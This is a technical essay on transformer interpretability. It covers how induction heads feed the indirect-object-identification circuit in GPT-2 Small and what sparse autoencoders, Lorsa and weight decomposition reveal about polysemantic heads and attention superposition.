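An induction head's output stays in the residual stream, so later heads can use it for something other than predicting the next token. The best-studied case is the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 Small, where induction heads help the model choose between two names. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies sentences like "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to", which should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

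The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Half of the explanation below depends on the order of the names. John is always the repeated name here, and Mary is always the answer. A sentence is John-first if its opening clause has "John and Mary", and Mary-first if it has "Mary and John".

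### How the model finds the remaining name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its contribution to a later component with the value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. This gave a circuit of 26 heads, whose main parts are:

| Heads | Where they act | Where they attend | What they contribute |
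|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0) | Second "John" | First "John" | A signal that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction heads (5.5, 6.9) | Second "John" | The token after the first "John" | The same kind of signal |
| Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | The final "to" | Second "John" | They copy the signal to "to" |
| Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | The final "to" | "Mary" | They raise the logit of "Mary" |

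The inhibition heads' output enters the queries of the name-mover heads and shifts their attention from the first "John" to "Mary".

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also pass the usual induction tests on repeated random tokens. In the name task, copying the token they attend to doesn't directly help, because at the second "John" it would promote "and" or "went", but the next word is "gave". Their output matters because the inhibition heads use it several tokens later.

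Heads 5.5 and 6.9 contribute unequally. When the researchers ran only the circuit and knocked out both heads, along with two weaker induction heads in layer 5, the logit difference was 0.97. Keeping only 5.5 of the four gave 2.12, and keeping only 6.9 gave 1.46. Head 5.1 isn't in the circuit, which fits its need for a longer match, because different tokens usually come before the two occurrences of "John".

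### A position signal without an explanation

The inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" by passing on the name itself (a token signal) or its position (a position signal). Wang and colleagues tested the two signals separately by replacing the inhibition heads' outputs in the original run with their outputs from altered sentences. Replacing the names with random ones in the same order removed the token signal but kept the position signal, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the two names in the opening clause kept the token signal but reversed the position signal, and the difference fell to −0.99, which means the model preferred "John".

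Six such combinations fit a simple sum:

$$D \approx 2.31\,s_{pos} + 0.99\,s_{tok}$$

Here $D$ is the logit difference, $s_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{tok}$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for the reversed one. The position signal therefore affects $D$ more than twice as much as the token signal does.

The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads. Altering this signal in those heads' outputs caused at least 88% of the drop caused by altering it in the inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position caused less than 8%.

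The researchers couldn't establish what the signal encodes. They ruled out absolute position, because taking the inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening left the logit difference at 3.57. They guessed that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead describes the main part of the signal as marking whether the name to avoid came first or second.

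### Three features at the second "John"

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal with their layer 5 SAE. At the second "John", they set one feature at a time to zero. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when zeroed. Removing the reconstruction error had little effect. The same three features stood out when the researchers tested only the route into the inhibition heads' values.

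Two of the features matter most in John-first sentences, and the third matters most in Mary-first ones. The texts that activate them suggest that the first two respond to a repeated token that previously came before "and", and the third to one that previously came after it. Head attribution traces all three mainly to head 5.5. This difference would not be visible in the attention pattern alone, because the head appears to do ordinary induction in both cases.

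The most influential features in two other layers are similar. Layer 6, which contains induction head 6.9, has two features for repeated tokens that came before "and", one of them specific to names. Layer 3, which contains duplicate-token head 3.0, has one for repeated tokens that came after "and" or "or". (The paper's label for this feature reverses the order, but nearly all its examples have the conjunction before the earlier copy.)

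The John-first features may simply reflect copying. The token after the first "John" is "and", so a head that attends to it and copies it will write something like "'and' comes next". That would explain why changing the name makes so little difference. In a Mary-first sentence the head attends to "went", so it must pick up other information there, perhaps that a pair of names has just ended. The ablations don't show how the third feature arises.

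### Does the signal depend on "and"?

The researchers had interpreted the features from a fairly quick look at examples, so they tested the idea without SAEs. They ran the model on an altered sentence, took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John", and inserted them into the run on the original sentence. They measured the resulting logit difference on a scale from 0%, its value when zeros replace the outputs, to 100%, its original value.

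One altered version had different names, plus extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. It kept only the order of the names around "and", yet preserved 93% of the logit difference. This is strong evidence against the guess about distance, but it doesn't rule out a signal for "first name" or "second name", because the altered sentences kept that order.

Kissane and colleagues replaced only the word "and" with "alongside". The names kept their order and positions, but just 43% of the logit difference remained. Five other replacements left between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus"). None of the six replacements should have affected a signal that only counted names.

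They conclude that the signal depends solely on whether the name came before or after "and". This is probably too strong, since a good part of the effect survives when "and" is replaced. The replacement that preserves the most of it is "plus", which joins two nouns much as "and" does. The layer 3 feature also responds to "or", and some of its top examples contain "&". The signal may therefore mark a name's position in a joined pair, with "and" being just the most common joining word. Part of the loss could also occur because phrases like "John including Mary" are odd. Separate results for the two name orders would help, because the induction heads attend to the replaced word only in John-first sentences.

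### The same features can attract or repel attention

To see how later heads use the signal, the researchers followed one route, from the layer 5 features through inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name-mover head 9.9. They broke this route's contribution to 9.9's attention score down into terms for pairs of features, using a residual-stream SAE for the key side. They looked at the score the final "to" gives to the second name in the opening clause, which always comes right after "and".

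Over 100 prompts, the eight possible pairs of four query features and two key features explained 62% of the variance in the scores, while all the terms involving a reconstruction error explained about 15%. Three of the query features were the ones found by ablation, and the fourth was for repeated tokens that came after "and". Both key features were active on names that followed "and".

| Opening clause | Query features | Name after "and" | Effect on its attention score |
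|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | Repeated name came before "and" | Mary, the answer | Raised |
| "Mary and John" | Repeated name came after "and" | John, the wrong name | Lowered |

The name "inhibition head" therefore describes only part of what head 8.6 does. In Mary-first sentences it steers attention away from the repeated name, but in John-first sentences it partly steers attention towards the answer. The 62% applies only to this route's contribution, so it doesn't show how much of head 9.9's total attention depends on the eight pairs.

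### Where the SAEs failed

Kissane and colleagues checked whether their SAEs preserve the information needed for the task. They replaced each attention layer's output with its SAE reconstruction, then measured the logit difference and how much the model's predictions changed overall.

| Layers | Logit difference with the reconstruction | Loss recovered on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clearly lower | 99% |
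| 1–6 | About the same | 78–90% |
| 7 and 8 | Clearly lower | 83% and 76% |
| 9–11 | Higher, but predictions change a lot | 83–89% |

The researchers suspect that the increase in layers 9 to 11, which is not an improvement, occurs because the SAEs lack features for heads that normally lower the logits of names. Without those features, the reconstructions would lose this suppression.

The SAEs worked for the previous-token and induction heads, but not for the inhibition and name-mover heads that use those heads' output, so the researchers couldn't build a feature circuit for the whole task. One suggested reason is that middle layers contain general features, such as "repeated token", while late layers may need a separate feature for each name. Such features would be rare in the training text and hard for an SAE to learn.

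Loss recovered was a poor guide to which SAEs would work. The layer 0 SAE has the best score but fails, while the layer 1 SAE has one of the worst and passes. Researchers therefore have to test an SAE on the specific task they want to use it for.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested SAEs more strictly on the same circuit, comparing them with a dictionary of known features built from labels for the two names and their order. The SAEs contained interpretable features for the task, but editing those features controlled the model less well than editing the labelled ones, even when the SAEs were trained on sentences from the task. The SAEs trained on these sentences also tended to split properties with two possible values into many features, often without a clear meaning. Name order is such a property,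 so finding two layer 5 features for John-first sentences doesn't show that the model uses two separate signals.

### What later work adds

At about the same time, Ge and colleagues did trace information from input to output in both name orders, and they also found differences between the orders. They combined SAEs with transcoders, which use sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. But they discarded reconstruction errors before tracing, so the trace omits any information those errors carry.

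*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 Medium and found that part of it works more generally to copy one item from a list of options. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats the position and token signals as separate variables to locate among the heads.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues did the most direct follow-up, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), without SAEs. They split a head's combined query and key matrices into pairs of directions and measured each earlier component's contribution along them. They then removed the largest contributions until the head stopped attending to the chosen token. Repeating this for earlier heads gave a separate circuit for each prompt.

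In GPT-2 Small, these circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, even though the prompts used 15 different wordings. Head 9.9 received very different signals in the two groups. In John-first sentences, four heads marked the second name with a feature that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 wrote the same feature at the final "to". This agrees well with the SAE result, which involved the same two heads and the same bias toward the second name. In Mary-first sentences, the labels referred more vaguely to parallel structure in general.

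The labels are only weak evidence that the signal concerns joined pairs rather than the word "and". A language model both wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a label that fitted better than chance. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

The results for other models are mixed. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and only then by language, so at least part of the signal doesn't depend on the English word. But in Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the prompt instead of name order. Other models of similar size may therefore not solve the task using the split that both methods found in GPT-2 Small.

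## Is the single head the right unit to count?

Counting a model's induction heads makes sense only if each head does one job and does it alone. If an induction head also predicts the ends of web links, that may be part of why the model has it. And if four heads together perform one copying operation, counting heads overstates the number of mechanisms.

### How many heads have one job?

Kissane and colleagues used their survey of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads to estimate how many have a single job. An annotator judged whether each head's top ten SAE features belonged together. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Another eight had only one or two exceptions, and four had features that fell clearly into two groups. The researchers concluded that more than 90% of the heads do at least two jobs.

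The survey identified several heads known from earlier research, which is reassuring because the annotator mostly didn't know which heads had been studied. All of the top ten features of head 6.9 were about induction, and all of those for head 4.11 fitted a previous-token head. But the survey identified only two of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6, so a head's top ten features don't always show its established function.

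Ten features is a small sample. If a tenth of a head's features served a second job, a random sample of ten would miss that job 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). The actual chance of missing it is probably higher, because the ten are chosen by a ranking that places features higher when they come mainly from one head. Features for a second job that the head shares with other heads would tend to fall outside the top ten.

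A head that does one general job can also be mistaken for a head that does several. All ten features of head 5.10 recognise some context and promote words related to it. The annotator labelled the head polysemantic because some of the contexts are unrelated, but the researchers admit that it could be a general "context" head. A literal induction head poses the same problem, since its features for "board", "you" and "boiled" look like a random assortment unless the reader notices that the head copies all three. The researchers' claim that unrelated features disprove that a head has one job is therefore too strong.

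Ablating head 10.2 showed that it both copies digits and helps to complete web links. This result depends less on anyone's grouping, although it came from artificial prompts. A single broader job might still cover both tasks, though it is hard to think of one. Similar checks of other heads on ordinary text gave messier results, often because the researchers had guessed too broad a job. For example, they guessed that a head continued any sequence when it continued only whole numbers.

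Luger and colleagues found a clearer example in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier research had studied this head because it helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. The head also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours cover most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at. When they plotted the head's query, key and output vectors along the directions in which each varies most, the behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots.

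Such plots can mislead, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect attention. Luger and colleagues therefore use them to form hypotheses. As a more direct test, they suggest finding weights for three separate heads that each perform one of the behaviours, then checking that together they reproduce the original head. They leave this to future work.

### When are several behaviours one job?

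The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that selects answers to multiple-choice questions also helps to label the sentiment of a text and to follow a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues think it probably has a single job, finding the content that the model has marked as relevant. Different features are active in each case, but the head's query, key and output vectors form one continuous cloud.

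They tested this by passing the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looking for other features that ended up nearby. The closest ones also marked some kind of relevant content, although they were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The key matrix removes most of the difference between them. When they repeated the test on the line-width head with a feature that represents years, the nearest neighbours were all about years.

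This is a better criterion than whether a person would group the behaviours together, because it depends on which differences the head preserves. But we can't apply it mechanically to induction. A literal induction head must keep the keys for "after *kettle*" and "after *web*" far apart, or it would confuse the two words. This test would therefore count matching as thousands of jobs, even though one rule describes them all.

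### Why a head can keep its jobs apart

An MLP neuron produces one number, which the layer multiplies by a fixed output direction. If a neuron is active on both Korean text and academic citations, it adds the same direction to the residual stream in both cases. Later layers need the activity of other neurons to tell the two apart, so the model is storing both concepts in superposition.

A head in GPT-2 Small writes in up to 64 dimensions. It can use some directions for copied digits and others for the ends of links, so later layers can distinguish the two jobs using this head's output alone. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition. They haven't determined whether the line-width head is in superposition, since its three jobs might also involve other heads.

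The rule about neurons has an exception. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that was weakly active on personal pronouns and strongly active on the "m" of "diplomacy". No other active neuron distinguished the two cases, so the model used the strength of the activation. For example, if an activation of $x$ gives three words the logits $x$, $3x-3$ and $5x-8$, then strengths of 1, 2 and 3 favour the first, second and third word respectively. The researchers produced this neuron by forcing activations to be very sparse and cutting the residual stream around the MLP, which badly damaged the model's performance, so the exception probably matters little for ordinary models.

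A single head can therefore keep several jobs separate without relying on other heads. If models do spread jobs over several heads, doing so must have some other advantage.

### Five attention units in two heads

Spreading behaviours across heads may let a model fit in more behaviours than it has heads. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly at Anthropic built a toy model to test this. They generated data with five artificial attention units, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, both mostly zeros. They then trained a model with two heads to reproduce the units' combined output after a ReLU.

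The model learned one thing, a mixing matrix with entries $m_{ra}$ that set how much of unit $a$ goes into head $r$. It used the same entries to mix the patterns $A^a$ and the OV matrices $W^a$. If the rows of $X$ are the residual stream vectors, the two heads together produce

$$\sum_{r=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_a m_{ra}A^a\Big)X\Big(\sum_b m_{rb}W^b\Big)=\sum_{a,b}(m_a\cdot m_b)\,A^aXW^b$$

before the ReLU, where $m_a$ is the pair of entries for unit $a$. The terms with $a=b$ are the five outputs the model should produce, at full strength if each $m_a$ has length one. Every other term is interference, in which the heads attend according to one unit and copy according to another. Interference disappears only if all five pairs are perpendicular, and a plane has room for just two perpendicular directions.

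The trained model arranged the five pairs much as earlier toy models of superposition arranged features. In those models, five features in two dimensions can settle at the corners of a regular pentagon. In an exact pentagon, $m_a\cdot m_b$ is 0.31 for neighbouring corners and −0.81 for the others. These are large errors, but sparse patterns and OV matrices make most of the interference terms zero, and the ReLU removes any remaining error that pushes an output below zero. When the OV matrices were dense, the researchers tended not to see superposition, as one would expect, since interference would then affect almost every output.

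The toy model has an easier task than a real layer in one respect. It receives the five attention patterns as input and can subtract one from another, while a real head must compute its pattern from queries and keys, with positive weights that sum to one. So the experiment shows that sharing heads could be worthwhile if suitable patterns were available, but it doesn't show that transformers learn to do this.

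### Replacing a layer with thousands of narrow heads

He and colleagues looked for attention units in real models with Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. They trained a much wider attention layer to predict the output of the original one from the same residual stream. Each of its heads, called units here to avoid confusion with the model's own, reads one number from each earlier position and writes in one direction:

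$$z_i^u=\sum_j A^u_{ij}\,(w_v^u\cdot x_j),\qquad \hat{y}_i=\sum_{u\in T_i} z_i^u\,w_o^u$$

Here $A^u$ is the attention pattern of unit $u$, and $w_v^u$ and $w_o^u$ are vectors rather than the matrices of an ordinary head. $T_i$ contains the $K$ units with the largest activations $z_i^u$ at position $i$, and only these units contribute to $\hat{y}_i$. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}_i$ and the output of the original layer.

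| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Units that share each set | 64 | 128 |
| Units active per token ($K$) | 64 | 128 |
| Weights per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Weights per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

The units share query and key weights because separate ones would add too many parameters. In Pythia-160M, each unit would need about 98,000 weights to compute where it attends, and only 1,536 to read and write. Sharing reduces the 98,000 to 1,536 per unit. He et al. found that Lorsa did much worse when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, or when there were fewer sets of query and key weights than original heads.

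A group of 64 units with shared weights is therefore almost an ordinary head, except that the layer can switch each of the group's output dimensions on or off. The original heads also seem to contain most of the necessary attention patterns. When the researchers fixed Lorsa's query and key weights to those of the original model, Lorsa left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. When Lorsa learned its own query and key weights, that figure fell only to about 11.2%.

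Many of the resulting units are easy to recognise, such as those that perform induction on last names, abbreviations or Italian text. In Llama-3.1-8B, three units fetch the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

To compare the units with SAE features, He and colleagues used the same kind of automatic test as Gemma Scope 2, with GPT-4o writing and testing the explanations. They made 24 comparisons in Pythia-160M, two for each layer, one about where a unit or feature is active and the other about which earlier tokens it draws on. At a 5% threshold, about one of the 24 would be significant by chance. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference, so the two methods look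 about equally interpretable on this test.

### One unit, two induction heads

The induction unit for "you" in Pythia-160M attends to an earlier "you" when the word before it, such as "thank" or "with", matches the current word. He and colleagues traced this unit to the original heads by expressing each head's output as a combination of the Lorsa units' outputs. Heads 5.0 and 5.7 each supply about half of the "you" unit. Both heads perform induction, but in a separate patching test, 5.0 contributed more than six times as much to induction as 5.7 did.

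The paper is inconsistent about how common such sharing is. The main text reports that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, while the appendix reports about half, with a quarter over two heads and a quarter over three or more. The appendix counts the fewest heads that together supply 90% of a unit. A unit that gets 88% from one head and 12% from another would count as spread over two, so "half" may exaggerate the amount of sharing.

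Finding a unit shared between heads is also not enough to establish superposition. The additive heads that Singh and colleagues found would produce the same result, because two general copiers that each raise the logit of a repeated word would both contribute to the "you" unit. Lorsa gives copied words their own units, so it could also find units for "thank" and "board" shared between the same two heads. The heads would then seem to hold many units in superposition when both were only copying. The units that share the heads should have different functions to count as superposition in a useful sense.

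### What would confirm attention superposition?

In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported significant evidence of attention superposition. A year later, Luger and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, wrote that they suspected it occurs but had no confirmed example in a real language model. The two statements are compatible because the earlier evidence was statistical and didn't identify a particular case.

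That evidence came from the 100,000-feature networks described earlier, which Jermyn and colleagues call multi-token transcoders. If $s_k(j)$ is the activation of feature $k$ at source position $j$, $\ell_{kh}$ is its weight on the attention pattern of head $h$, and $d_k$ is its output direction, the network computes

$$\hat{y}_i=\sum_k d_k\sum_j\Big(\sum_h \ell_{kh}A^h_{ij}\Big)s_k(j)$$

Jermyn and colleagues compared this with a version that limited each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers describe the comparison as moderate evidence for superposition.

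But redundant heads could explain much of the difference. If two induction heads both copy "you", an unrestricted transcoder can represent this with one feature, while the restricted version needs one for each head, which alone would double the number of active features. Redundancy explains the unrelated tokens less easily, so the experiment still somewhat favours superposition. However, it is much better evidence that a single job is spread over several heads than that different jobs share a head.

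Luger and colleagues would accept as a convincing case a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. They exclude the heads that jointly decide where to break a line, because each can be interpreted alone. The "you" unit also fails this test, since heads 5.0 and 5.7 are both recognisable induction heads. Another convincing case would be a behaviour hidden in the weak activations of many heads whose strong activations suggest that they do something else.

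This standard may be too strict, because two heads could share jobs in superposition even if each one is interpretable. The toy model suggests a test that doesn't depend on interpretability. If two jobs share the same heads, they should interfere when both are active, and the size of the error should follow from how much each job uses each head. If the heads were just redundant copiers, there would be no reason to expect such errors between unrelated jobs. Researchers would also have to rule out a simpler solution in which every head has an ordinary job. An earlier Anthropic toy task seemed to need superposition, but a commenter later argued that one copying head and one head that lowers the logit of the token it attends to could solve it perfectly.

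### A newer method finds shared previous-token behaviour

Perhaps the closest thing to a confirmed example comes from a method that decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

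$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

where piece $c$ reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. Training favours pieces of which only a few matter for any given input. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when the remaining pieces are removed, fully or partly, including in combinations that an adversarial search has chosen to do the most damage. The query matrix covers all the heads in a layer, so one of its pieces can affect several heads at once.

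One head in the model's second layer looks like a standard previous-token head, but only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token, and other heads in the layer also attend to that token. The researchers found one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix that, in several heads, interact most strongly when tokens are close together. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference.

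The same query piece also interacts with a different key piece, which matters mainly on punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together, the two pieces direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text, at distances that vary by head. The previous-token head therefore performs at least two functions and shares both with other heads. This comes close to the definition of attention superposition.

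Still, the shared pieces may show only that the heads use the same input. Both pieces in the previous-token behaviour matter on more than 96% of tokens. Because every head involved uses them almost everywhere, a method that favours few pieces is unlikely to learn a separate one for each head. Bushnaq and colleagues also found weak signs that the heads read largely different information from the previous token. They suggest that the model might use several heads because together they can read more of the residual stream than one head could. In that case, the heads would be splitting the work of one large previous-token head, much as two induction heads might each copy part of what they attend to.

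### What each method leaves undecomposed

| Method | Source of the attention patterns | What it leaves undecomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | The model's own heads, which have already moved the information | Why the heads attend where they do; which earlier positions matter, unless a researcher traces them |
| Multi-token transcoder (Jermyn and colleagues) | Fixed mixes of the model's own patterns | Why those patterns arise |
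| Lorsa (He and colleagues) | New query and key weights, shared by groups of units | The shared weights, which still have 64 or 128 dimensions |
| Weight decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Interactions between pieces of the query and key matrices | Which pieces make up one behaviour |

For induction, a multi-token transcoder improves on an SAE by assigning each feature a fixed mix of heads and showing the feature's activation at both the source and the destination. But it would not help explain why head 5.1 needs a longer match than 5.5, because it takes both heads' attention patterns as given. Lorsa might help, since it has to learn where to attend. However, He and colleagues could not find pairs of Lorsa units in different layers that work together the way a previous-token head and an induction head do.

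Splitting the weights into smaller pieces creates the opposite problem. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the behaviour of attending to punctuation is associated with at least 17 pieces of the value matrix. They developed a way to group pieces but rarely used it, because most pieces were interpretable alone. Anyone counting behaviours would still have to decide which pieces belong together.

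*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits one head at a time, using the singular vectors of the head's combined query and key matrix to write its attention score as a sum of separate terms. In a toy model, a few terms dominated the score only when the features that the head matches were present. In the Pythia heads tested on the name-copying task, the scores generally came to depend on fewer terms during training. The method could help separate the jobs of a polysemantic head, but singular vectors are perpendicular and limited in number, so they can't give every job its own direction if the head has more jobs than dimensions.

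The number of Lorsa units or SAE features can't replace a count of heads either. Researchers choose that number before training, and He and colleagues found that most of their Lorsa units and attention SAE features were inactive. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trace this to attention outputs effectively occupying only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Many randomly initialised features therefore start out in directions where there is little to represent. Initialising features within the occupied dimensions and using a different optimiser reduced dead features from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million features. Wang, Ge and colleagues think attention outputs occupy so few dimensions partly because heads write in overlapping directions. Either superposition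 or several heads copying the same words would produce this overlap.

SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa also limit each unit to one output direction, which is why they split copying by token. Jermyn and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid this with a wide replacement layer whose heads could have any number of dimensions. They penalised each head by

$$\big[N(W_{QK})\,N(W_{OV})\big]^{\beta},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1$$

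where $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the combined matrices of its two circuits, and $N$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which serves as a smooth substitute for the number of dimensions it uses. Suppose every singular value is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.75. Two unrelated jobs with one dimension in each circuit cost $4^{0.75}\approx2.8$ in a single head but only 2 in separate heads, so the penalty favours splitting them. A copying job that uses four dimensions to match and four to copy costs $16^{0.75}=8$ in one head. Splitting the copying among four heads, each of which needs the whole matching circuit, would cost about 11.3.

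This penalty nearly defines the right unit, because it separates unrelated jobs but keeps copying as one unit. In practice, the replacement layer learned some heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy and the researchers turned to simpler experiments. They suspect the training setup was at fault rather than the idea.

Even a successful replacement layer would cover only one layer of the model, while GPT-2 Small has induction heads in at least two. Jermyn and colleagues found signs that this matters in an 18-layer model. They trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contained the model's clearest induction heads. A single SAE for both layers needed only about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error, so the two layers must carry much related information. If heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 Small share a job in the same way,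 any method that treats layers separately will count it twice.
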